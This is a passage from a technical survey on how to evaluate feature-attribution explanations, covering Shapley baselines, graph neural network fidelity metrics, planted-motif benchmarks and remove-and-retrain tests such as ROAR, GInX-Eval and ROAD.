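*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a two-input model that outputs its first input, so f = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always the same. In the case considered here, both are 1. An unknown input can be filled in two ways. A conditional average, like f̄, uses only values that occur together with the known input. An unconditional average uses all values, in their usual proportions.

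| Known inputs | Conditional average output | Unconditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averages, learning x₂ raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. Each input then gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. With unconditional averages, the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

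The example also shows a weakness in the two-term formula. If an evaluator removes x₁ and keeps x₂, f̄ is 1, so the reliance term is 1 − 1 = 0, even though x₁ is the only input the model uses. Any drop in output then counts as off-distribution effect. The two terms always add up to the total change, but the first measures reliance only when the remaining parts don't reveal what was removed.

In graphs, the parts that remain often indicate what was removed. Deleting one nitrogen–oxygen bond from an NO2 group leaves a fragment that, in most realistic data, belongs to an NO2 group, so f̄ barely falls even if the network depends heavily on that bond. On BA-2motifs, a network could score well by detecting only houses and outputting "cycle" whenever it finds none. Deleting the cycle from a cycle graph would then leave the output unchanged, and a drop near zero would accurately reflect how the network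 works. The formula would still give a reliance of about 0.45, cancelled by an off-distribution effect.

Janzing and colleagues support unconditional averages with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number fed into the program. Changing the number doesn't change the object or the program's other inputs, so they argue that the effect of setting one input should be averaged over the usual values of the others, without conditioning. They also tested conditional and unconditional averages on linear models, where they took the correct credit for a feature to be its weight times its distance from its mean. Unconditional averages came much closer to this value. But unconditional Shapley values equal that value for a linear model, so using it as the standard assumes that unconditional averages are correct.

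Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional averages in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where realistic data lie. Their most direct argument is that unconditional averages require running a network on spliced inputs from outside this region, where its behaviour is uncontrolled. They call this problem "garbage-in-garbage-out". It does no harm in the example of Janzing and colleagues, because f = x₁ is a known formula that holds everywhere, but there is no such assurance for a neural network.

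A task with a known answer illustrates the harm. Each synthetic data point has 20 features, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1 per cent of points that are outliers, the first five features have switched to the opposite value, so those five explain why the point is an outlier. A detector found the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest scores. With unconditional averages, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional averages.

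The splicing was the cause, because combining features near 1 from one data point with features near 0 from another creates an outlier that wasn't in the data. The demonstration is clear, but the example favours Frye and colleagues' argument, since an outlier detector is designed to react to unusual combinations. Most classifiers should react less.

In another experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. The unconditional Shapley values for sex were zero in the altered version, while conditional values were similar for both versions. Zero is correct by the standard of Janzing and colleagues, because changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. But the altered network presumably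 recovers much the same information from other entries, and an auditor who saw only the zero could conclude that the bias had gone.

Conditional explanations, in turn, cannot distinguish between two models that give identical outputs on all realistic data, however differently the models work inside. Frye and colleagues also prove that, as a model approaches the best possible one, its conditional explanation approaches a description of how the features predict the label in the data, which contains nothing specific to the model.

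Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked each loan applicant's features by both methods and set the top ones to their average values. The unconditional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that method ranks features by how much the output changes when they are set to their averages. The experiment does show that the unconditional method suits an applicant who wants to know what to change.

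The other experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was of a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it could easily pick the wrong one. Conditional averages spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking, even though it credits genes that the model doesn't use. When features are independent, the two methods agree. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as a source of controversy.

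Janzing and colleagues ask what the model would output if someone changed one of its inputs and nothing else, while Frye and colleagues ask how much the information in that input matters to the model's output on realistic data. Plain edge deletion is closer to the first question because it ignores what usually accompanies the remaining edges, though it uses one fixed substitute where Janzing and colleagues average over many realistic values. A chemist who wants to know which bonds make the network call ordinary molecules mutagenic is asking something closer to the second question, and can use a fidelity curve to answer it only if the off-distribution effect is small.

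## What tests with planted answers show about plain fidelity

Nobody can calculate the off-distribution effect for real molecules, because f̄ is unknown. But an evaluator can check whether a fidelity score ranks explanations correctly when some are known to be better than others.

The usual way to test a fidelity metric is to plant the answer. A program generates random graphs, attaches a small motif that determines the label, and records which edges belong to it. A sound metric should then give the motif a good score, provided the network learned to use the whole motif.

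A stricter test degrades the planted explanation in steps, for example by replacing 25, 50 and then 75 per cent of its edges with random ones. The score should get worse at every step. Researchers often summarise the result with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of scores in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the intact explanation scores 0.60 and the degraded versions score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.20, five of the six pairs are in the right order and tau is 0.67. The test assumes that each replacement makes the explanation worse for the network, which is false if the network needs only part of the motif.

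The third design uses bad rankings as controls. A random ranking should score poorly, but not terribly, because a random half of the edges contains about half the motif. An inverted ranking, which puts the motif's edges last, should score worst if the network ignores everything outside the motif.

### The control rankings in GInX-Eval

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues scored true, random and inverted rankings alongside common explainers. The graphs came from six datasets. MUTAG, Benzene and BBBP contain molecules, BA-2Motifs and BA-HouseGrid are synthetic, and MNISTbin consists of handwritten zeros and ones converted to graphs. All except BBBP have a known explanation. The faithfulness score was one minus Fid−, the average change in the true class's probability when the network received only the explanation, so 1 is the best score.

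The true explanation scored only about 0.5 on every dataset that had one, except Benzene. This is a poor score, because we would expect it from a network that couldn't tell the motifs apart when each was shown alone. Suppose a network is certain and correct on complete graphs, half of which contain a house and half a grid, but gives every lone motif a 0.8 probability of being a house. The true class's probability then falls by 0.2 for houses and 0.8 for grids, so the score is exactly 0.5. Any other fixed output would give the same score.

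The inverted control ranking came first by a wide margin on MNISTbin, and the random control came first on BA-2Motifs. However, the explanations differed in size, because Amara and colleagues scored the controls on every edge with a non-zero weight but the explainers on only their top ten edges. The table shows how much of the graph the true and inverted explanations contained.

| Dataset | True explanation | Inverted explanation |
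|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 22% | 78% |
| BA-HouseGrid | 6% | 94% |
| Benzene | 18% | 82% |
| MNISTbin | 24% | 76% |
| MUTAG | 4% | 96% |

On MNISTbin, ten edges are roughly 4 per cent of an average graph, so the inverted explanation had about 19 times as many edges as an explainer's. Keeping more of the graph usually improves Fid−, which alone might have put the inverted ranking first. The random ranking had a similar advantage because it gave nearly every edge some weight. These two wins are therefore weak evidence against using fidelity to compare explanations of the same size, although the true explanation's low scores are still a problem for it.

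The explainers' rankings were unstable too. With soft removal, Grad-CAM (a gradient method) and Occlusion led on four datasets, but GNNExplainer did better on BA-2Motifs and BBBP. The top three under soft removal differed from the top three under hard removal on every dataset except Benzene. Some of this is expected, since different networks may suit different explainers and the two kinds of removal measure different things.

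A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence because it removed the same share of edges under each ranking. Each BA-HouseGrid graph has 80 base nodes with two to five motifs attached, and the motifs hold about 6 per cent of the edges. Following the inverted ranking can therefore remove 90 per cent of the edges without touching a motif. The network's accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell. Accuracy also fell on MUTAG with both kinds of removal. When Amara and colleagues trained the networks further on the reduced graphs, accuracy under the inverted ranking held steady, so the remaining edges were still enough to determine the label. The original networks might have used the deleted edges, but the more natural explanation is that they had not been trained on graphs like these.

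### How far reduced inputs lie from the data

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues used two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, to plot the network's vectors in two dimensions. With both methods, fragments of toxic molecules lie among non-toxic ones, so the overlap probably isn't an artefact of either. Both methods keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the width of a gap in the plots means little.

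The plots don't show that the fragments are strange to the network. We might expect a strange input to lie far from all ordinary molecules, but the fragments lie close to one class of them.

*MixupExplainer* (2023) and *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) directly measure the distance between the network's last-layer vectors for complete graphs and those for the true explanations alone. In the second paper, filling in the missing part of the graph with generated content reduced this distance by 36 per cent on average, and by 52 per cent on BA-2Motifs. But the vectors come from the classifier under test, so some of the distance may arise because the classifier relied on the missing part.

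Measuring distance in the data avoids this difficulty. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates the density of the original series and checks whether altered series fall in low-density regions. It also compares the original and altered sets as wholes, and finds that ordinary masking moves series further from the data than the paper's own method does. These distances measure how unusual an input is, which may not match how well a classifier handles it.

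For images, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) instead measures how removing pixels changes the classifier's predictions. It treats the change from removing random pixels as an estimate of the off-distribution effect, so a useful metric should score real explainers well above random removal. Random pixels can also contain evidence, so the estimate includes some of the classifier's reliance on those pixels.

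### When the network ignores the planted motif

All these tests treat the planted motif as the correct explanation, but it may not be. A network can reach the right label without relying on the motif. An accurate explainer will then disagree with the motif, and a metric that gives the motif a low score may be right. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a 2021 paper by Faber and others, is the usual reference for this objection.

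In BA-2Motifs, one class contains a house and the other a five-node cycle. The house is a square with a triangular roof, and deleting the edge between the roof and the square leaves a five-node cycle. A network therefore needs to detect only the triangle, or even the extra edge, to tell the classes apart. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found something similar in a task where the network had to label the nodes of planted houses. The square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, so the full house was not the smallest correct explanation. Amara and colleagues designed BA-HouseGrid so that neither motif contains the other, which removes this shortcut.

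*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes two more problems. A weak network may have learned a different rationale from the planted one, and some planted answers are so easy that picking a node or edge at random finds them. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Scarcity of Benchmarks for Graph XAI*, blame a "chronic scarcity of benchmark datasets" for slow progress in the field.

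A test can be designed to reduce the off-distribution problem. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, generated graphs with planted motifs, either triangles or pentagons. They made each negative example by generating a positive one and deleting one random edge from every motif. Because the training graphs include many broken motifs, breaking another one produces an input similar to those used in training. Keeping only the motif would still produce an input unlike the training graphs.

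Some tests with planted answers support the use of removal scores. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) combines how often removing an explanation changes the predicted class and how often the explanation alone preserves it into one score. On two synthetic datasets and one set of mutagenic molecules, this score ranked explainers in much the same order as agreement with the known answers. So the off-distribution effect doesn't always distort the ranking. But the result covers only three datasets, and two measures can agree on which explainers are better while both misjudge individual explanations.

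### Networks built by hand

Setting a network's weights by hand is another way to be sure what it relies on. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, turned to benchmarks that are true to the model because there were no reliable answers about which edges matter. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 networks that take real molecules as input and each output a positive value only if the molecule contains a particular chemical motif. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, including many chosen for resembling the motif without containing it.

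GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did little better than random on most motifs, even though no network had a shortcut that could explain the poor results. Integrated Gradients did best, but its results depended on the network's final step. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network, with final steps that combine the atoms' values differently but give the same yes-or-no answers. Integrated Gradients ranked all motif atoms above all non-motif atoms, in every test molecule, for 11 of the 14 motifs with one final step and for only one motif with the other.

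The correct explanation for a hand-built network is known, but such networks are less useful for testing fidelity. They apply the same rule to a lone fragment as to a whole molecule, so they lack the erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs that makes fidelity doubtful for trained networks. A metric could therefore pass every test on hand-built networks and still fail on a trained classifier.

### Metrics that disagree with each other

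Even when the network and explanation are fixed, the faithfulness score depends on which changes the metric makes to the input. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that two faithfulness metrics can disagree by as much as their scale allows. For example, if a network responds to edges and ignores node features, a metric that zeroes the features outside the explanation will measure no change in the output, while one that deletes the edges outside it may measure a huge change.

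They also compared three networks that select a subgraph and then classify it. On synthetic graphs like the training data, LECI scored highest (81, against 78 for GSAT and 65 for CIGA) under a metric that could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph. GSAT scored highest (84, against 82 and 73) under a metric that only deleted edges from the rest. The leader also changed on graphs unlike the training data. The gaps between first and second place are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the rankings.

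They also show that Fid+ can fail to penalise irrelevant edges. Take a line of nodes and a one-layer network, so that the first node's label depends only on that node and its neighbour. One explanation contains just the edge between those two nodes, and another contains the entire line. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same Fid+, however many irrelevant edges the second contains. Comparing explanations at equal sparsity reduces this problem, since irrelevant edges then take up room that relevant ones could have used.

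Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of random edges from the explanation instead of all of them. If one edge matters and the evaluator deletes one at random, the chance of picking it is 1 in 2 for a two-edge explanation and 1 in 10 for a ten-edge one. In their experiment, the score from this method fell from 54 to 34 when the explanation grew from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent.

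A perfect score isn't always desirable either. Some networks are injective, meaning they never give two different graphs the same internal representation, so any change outside the explanation alters the output at least slightly. If the test requires that no outside change have any effect, the only explanation that passes is the whole graph (or, for a single node, everything within reach of its messages). That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned.

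### Explanations designed to mislead

Planted motifs show whether a metric recognises good explanations, while Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested whether metrics catch bad ones. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, they trained self-explaining networks to highlight irrelevant nodes. In these networks, one part highlights a subgraph and another part predicts the class from it.

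In the synthetic dataset, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which reveal nothing about the label. The first part of the network compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, then highlights the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The second part predicts the label from the highlighted node. The network was at least 99 per cent accurate, although its explanations included none of the red or blue nodes.

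The table gives the percentage of such explanations that an auditor using each metric would reject, as a range over three networks. Higher is better. MNISTsp consists of digits converted to graphs, and SST2P of sentences.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 38–58 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 9–44 | 49–62 |

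The green node shows how a bad explanation can get a perfect Fid− score. If an evaluator keeps only that node, the graph has no red or blue nodes, so the comparison is a tie and the network's rule for ties selects green again, leaving the prediction unchanged. Fid+ fails on MUTAG for a different reason. The second part of the network reads the highlighted atoms, so removing them usually changes the prediction, even though they weren't the evidence for it. These figures come from networks that produce their own explanations, and the rates could differ for a separate explainer applied to an ordinary network. The problem can also arise without an attacker. After normal training, one network highlighted background pixels in digits that it classified with 87 per cent accuracy.

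Azzolin and colleagues propose EST, a metric that keeps the explanation and adds back many different selections of the rest of the graph. An auditor rejects the explanation if any of the resulting graphs changes the prediction. This catches more bad explanations, but a single off-distribution graph can make the auditor reject a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept that risk because, without access to the model or the data distribution, an auditor can't tell whether the prediction changed because the graph was off-distribution or because it lacked something the model relies on.

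## Retraining the model on reduced inputs

A model may be unreliable on reduced inputs because it never saw any in training. One remedy is to remove the top-ranked parts from every training input, train a model on what is left, and test it on inputs reduced in the same way. The reduced inputs are then no longer off-distribution for the model. If accuracy still falls, the removed parts probably held information about the label that the remaining parts lack.

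### ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for image classifiers under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Run the explainer on every training image and every test image, and rank the pixels of each.
3. Replace the top 10 per cent of the pixels in every image with the average colour.
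4. Train a new classifier of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
5. Record its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this for five separately trained classifiers and average the results.
6. Go back to step 3 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers with ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They used two controls that ignore the classifier: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which scores pixels by how close they are to a visible edge.

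With a random ranking, replacing 90 per cent of the pixels cut the original classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

The table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. Lower is better for the explainer.

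| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradients | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients that passes only positive signals back through the network) mostly did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues write that they did worse at every level on all three datasets, but their figures show Guided Backprop slightly ahead of random at 10 per cent on all three. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the methods it averages, except when combined with Guided Backprop, where it beat random at 10 and 30 per cent. These exceptions matter because people usually want small explanations.

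Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat a random ranking by a wide margin. Both score 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes their variance, so both ignore whether a score is positive or negative. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without noisy copies, raised them slightly above random, so part of their failure came from ranking by signed instead of absolute value. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also treats sign as a problem for these tests, and concentrates on removing the lowest-ranked features first.

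These numbers are from 2018 and cover only gradient methods on one image classifier design, so they are a poor guide to newer explainers. The test itself is still in use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) calls it widely used and lists applications to images, text, graphs and time series.

### GInX-Eval: fine-tuning on reduced graphs

Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs in *GInX-Eval*. They start from the trained network and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the reduced graphs, instead of training a new one from scratch. For each share *t* from 0.1 to 0.9, they delete the top-ranked share *t* of the edges from every training and test graph, fine-tune the network and compute:

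GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy

GInX(0) is the original network's error rate, and a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. To summarise how well an explainer orders the edges, they add up the rises and give early ones more weight:

EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8 of (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)]

Here are two invented explainers that do the same total damage:

| Share removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
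|---|---|---|---|---|
| GInX of explainer A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GInX of explainer B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

- EdgeRank of A: 1.0 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.39
- EdgeRank of B: 1.0 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.33

A scores higher because it puts the informative edges first. But the score also depends on the total rise. Rearranging the sum shows that EdgeRank is roughly the area under the GInX curve minus the starting error rate. An explainer whose GInX rose by 0.20 at the first step and then stayed flat would therefore get only 0.20, less than B.

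Fine-tuned networks lost little accuracy when edges were removed. Deleting half the edges of the MUTAG graphs at random lowered accuracy only from 91 to 85 per cent. On MNISTbin, whose graphs are made from handwritten digits, no ranking raised GInX by more than about 0.01, probably because the position and brightness recorded at each node are enough to identify the digit.

By this test, random deletion removed more informative edges than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, PGExplainer and RCExplainer. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer, GSAT and D4Explainer (which generates explanations with a model trained on the whole dataset) did about as well as random deletion when Amara and colleagues compared explainers near the size of the known explanation. This nearly reverses the fidelity results, where Grad-CAM and Occlusion had led on four of the six datasets. However, the paper is inconsistent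 about PGExplainer and RCExplainer. In another passage, Amara and colleagues describe their GInX scores as good and criticize only how they order the edges.

Failing to beat the random ranking is also weaker evidence against an explanation method here than it seems. On every dataset with a known explanation except Benzene, the random ranking reduced accuracy about as much as the true one. Random deletion is a strong baseline on graphs because it breaks motifs. A house motif has six edges, so deleting 30 per cent of a graph's edges at random leaves a given house intact only about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). The true ranking did do better on BA-HouseGrid, where accuracy fell sharply after 10 per cent of the edges were removed, whereas under the random ranking it began to fall only after 20 per cent.

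### The retrained model is not the one being explained

An explanation describes one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new models trained on the reduced inputs. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes an image explainer, notes that the score therefore indicates how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model. They reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They support ROAR with an artificial dataset of 16 features, generated as:

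**x** = **a**z/10 + **d**η + **ε**/10, with the label "yes" if z > 0

Here z is the signal, η is a noise term shared by all the features, and ε is a little extra noise. The vector **a** is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues tested a linear model using the worst possible ranking, in which the other 12 features are removed first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score.

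The formula allows another interpretation. The 12 features contain no signal, but they do measure the shared noise, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. Fitting the model by least squares, as Hooker and colleagues did, generally gives them non-zero weights for this reason. Removing them leaves the noise in place, so the original model's accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. If reliance means the effect of changing one input and nothing else, as Janzing and colleagues take it to mean, then the original model did rely on the 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly detected this. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model does not need them.

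The reply also fails in the other direction, because a ranking can score well without containing any information about the model. Song and colleagues prove this with two random binary features, the first of which always equals the label. Suppose half the models use the first feature and half use the second, and an explainer correctly identifies which one each model uses. After the identified feature is removed, a retrained model can still predict the label in half the cases. If a rule instead picks the first feature every time, whatever the model, retrained accuracy always falls to chance, so ROAR scores this rule higher than the correct explainer.

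Something similar happens with photographs in CUB-200, a set of bird pictures. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from each image, then retrained the classifier. With half the image removed, accuracy was 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, it was 62 and 5 per cent. Neither ranking uses the classifier, but a rectangle hides whole regions, whereas a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours.

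ROAR should therefore favour smooth importance maps, which remove pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several explainers and controls on three datasets, and the blurred version scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that its own maps scored about as well as the best methods once smoothed. The same bias may have helped VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

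Song and colleagues stress, correctly, that blurring can't add information about the model, but a map can deserve a better score without gaining information. Reversing an upside-down ranking, for example, adds no information but clearly improves the ranking. Blurring might likewise average out errors in a noisy map. The rectangles are better evidence of a bias, because there was nothing in them to clean up.

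### Redundant features hide each other

Suppose two features, A and B, each always match the label, and a model relies only on A. An explainer correctly ranks A first. When the evaluator removes A and retrains, the new model learns to use B, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. ROAR therefore gives this ranking the same score as one that put a useless feature first. Accuracy falls only once the evaluator has removed both A and B.

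| Removed | Original model's accuracy | Retrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A | 50% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

Hooker and colleagues respond that measuring at several levels should reveal such a group of features, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last of them is removed. That works if the explainer also ranks B near the top. But an explainer faithful to this model need not rank B highly, since the model ignores B.

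Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this through Recursive ROAR, which runs the explainer again after each round of training. The evaluator masks the top 10 per cent of the words, retrains the model, explains the new model's predictions, masks the next 10 per cent by the new ranking, and repeats the process. In the example above, the model retrained without A uses B, so a faithful explainer now ranks B first and the next round removes it. Recursive ROAR matched the best possible removal curve on the artificial data with 16 features when the explanation was the weights of a linear model, but ordinary ROAR did not.

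Redundancy also mattered on real text. One task was to detect diabetes from hospital records, which are repetitive and about 2,200 words long. On that task, gradient rankings beat random masking only under the recursive version.

Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve by a relative area. They take the area between the random curve and the explainer's curve and divide it by the area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked. A score of 100 per cent would mean that performance fell to its floor at once, and a negative score means that the explainer did worse than random overall. They tested two kinds of text classifier, an LSTM (which reads a text word by word) and RoBERTa (a pretrained transformer), on eight datasets. The table shows three, IMDB (film reviews), SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and bAbI-3 (artificial questions that need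 three facts to answer).

| Dataset | Model | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | LSTM | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | LSTM | 73.0 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3 | RoBERTa | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No explainer was best in every setting. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was the better of these two explainers for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Some of the estimates are rough, especially the −27.9, but differences this large suggest that a ranking of explainers from one model and task won't hold for another.

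Recursive ROAR addresses redundancy but moves further from the original model, because every ranking after the first round explains a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates a model architecture and can't evaluate one trained model. It may help someone choose an explainer for RoBERTa on film reviews, but it can't verify the explanation of a particular prediction.

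### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

A retrained model can learn from the pattern of removed inputs. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and the evaluator paints it grey. The retrained classifier can then infer the answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a low score to an explainer that correctly identified the object.

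They make the argument general with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let C be the class, R the reduced image, and M the mask, meaning the record of which pixels the evaluator removed. Then:

I(R; C) = I(C; R | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | R)

The left side is the information about the class in the reduced image, and it limits the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. The first term on the right, which is the part we want, is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once we know the mask. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the reduced image. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

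Rong and colleagues measured this leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. Another small network identified almost perfectly which pixels an evaluator had replaced with a fixed value, so a retrained classifier could in principle use the mask too.

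Leakage might also explain an odd ImageNet result. Besides removing the top-ranked pixels, Hooker and colleagues ran a version that keeps them. A classifier trained on only the top tenth of pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients, reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom tenth reached 68.2. Both beat a random tenth, at about 63.5. Both sets come with a mask whose shape depends on the object, and the classifier could have learned from that shape. It would be strange for the pixels themselves to be unusually informative at both ends of the ranking.

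The effect also distorts comparisons between explainers. When Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. They attribute much of this disagreement to the masks, and their own test, ROAD, replaces removed pixels with blends of neighbouring pixels to make the mask harder to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a separate ROAD test because of the leakage in ordinary deletion and insertion scores.

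In text, the leak can come from the labels. Evaluators usually explain the score for the true class, as Madsen and colleagues did. Suppose "bad" is strong evidence for a negative review. The explainer ranks it high in negative reviews, so the evaluator masks it there but leaves it in positive ones. In the new training data, a visible "bad" then indicates a positive review. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly when 60 per cent of the words were masked, which shouldn't happen if masking only destroys information. Madsen and colleagues argue that this kind of leak can make a faithful explainer look unfaithful, but not the reverse.

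Deleting parts of a graph can leave traces, as greying out pixels in an image can. If an evaluator deletes the bonds of an NO2 group but keeps the atoms, a retrained network can learn that an unattached nitrogen and two unattached oxygens usually mean the molecule had such a group.

### The cost of retraining

Each combination of explainer, removal level and repeat requires its own training run. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, counting both the removing and the keeping versions, and trained five classifiers on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight explainers, five levels and three repeats, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found that evaluating one explainer took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 18 seconds without retraining.

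Graph networks are usually smaller. One fine-tuning run in *GInX-Eval* took between 24 seconds and about five minutes, depending on the dataset and network. At 225 seconds a run, ten levels and five repeats still take about three hours per explainer. Amara and colleagues recommend their test for checking other metrics and known explanations, not for routine use. The explainer must also process the whole training set, which rules out slow methods even when the network trains quickly.

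### Training a model to follow the explanation

Zhang and colleagues, whose triangle and pentagon graphs limited the off-distribution problem, also judge explainers by training a network, but they leave the graphs whole. Their Explanation-Generalization Score, published in February 2026, measures whether an explainer's output helps a new network handle unfamiliar data. They reason that if an explanation identifies what causes the label, a network that attends to it should keep working when other features of the data change.

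They mark the 30 per cent of nodes that an explainer scores highest in each graph and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among the marked nodes. They then look for this one pattern in all the positive training graphs and treat every node outside it as irrelevant. A new network trains on the complete graphs with an added penalty whenever its output is sensitive to an irrelevant node. Finally, they test it on graphs from a different range of some property, such as heavier molecules, and compare it with a network trained without the penalty:

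EGS = (accuracy of guided network − accuracy of ordinary network) / accuracy of ordinary network × 100%

If the ordinary network has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the unfamiliar graphs and the guided one has 0.84, the score is 5 per cent. Balanced accuracy counts both classes equally.

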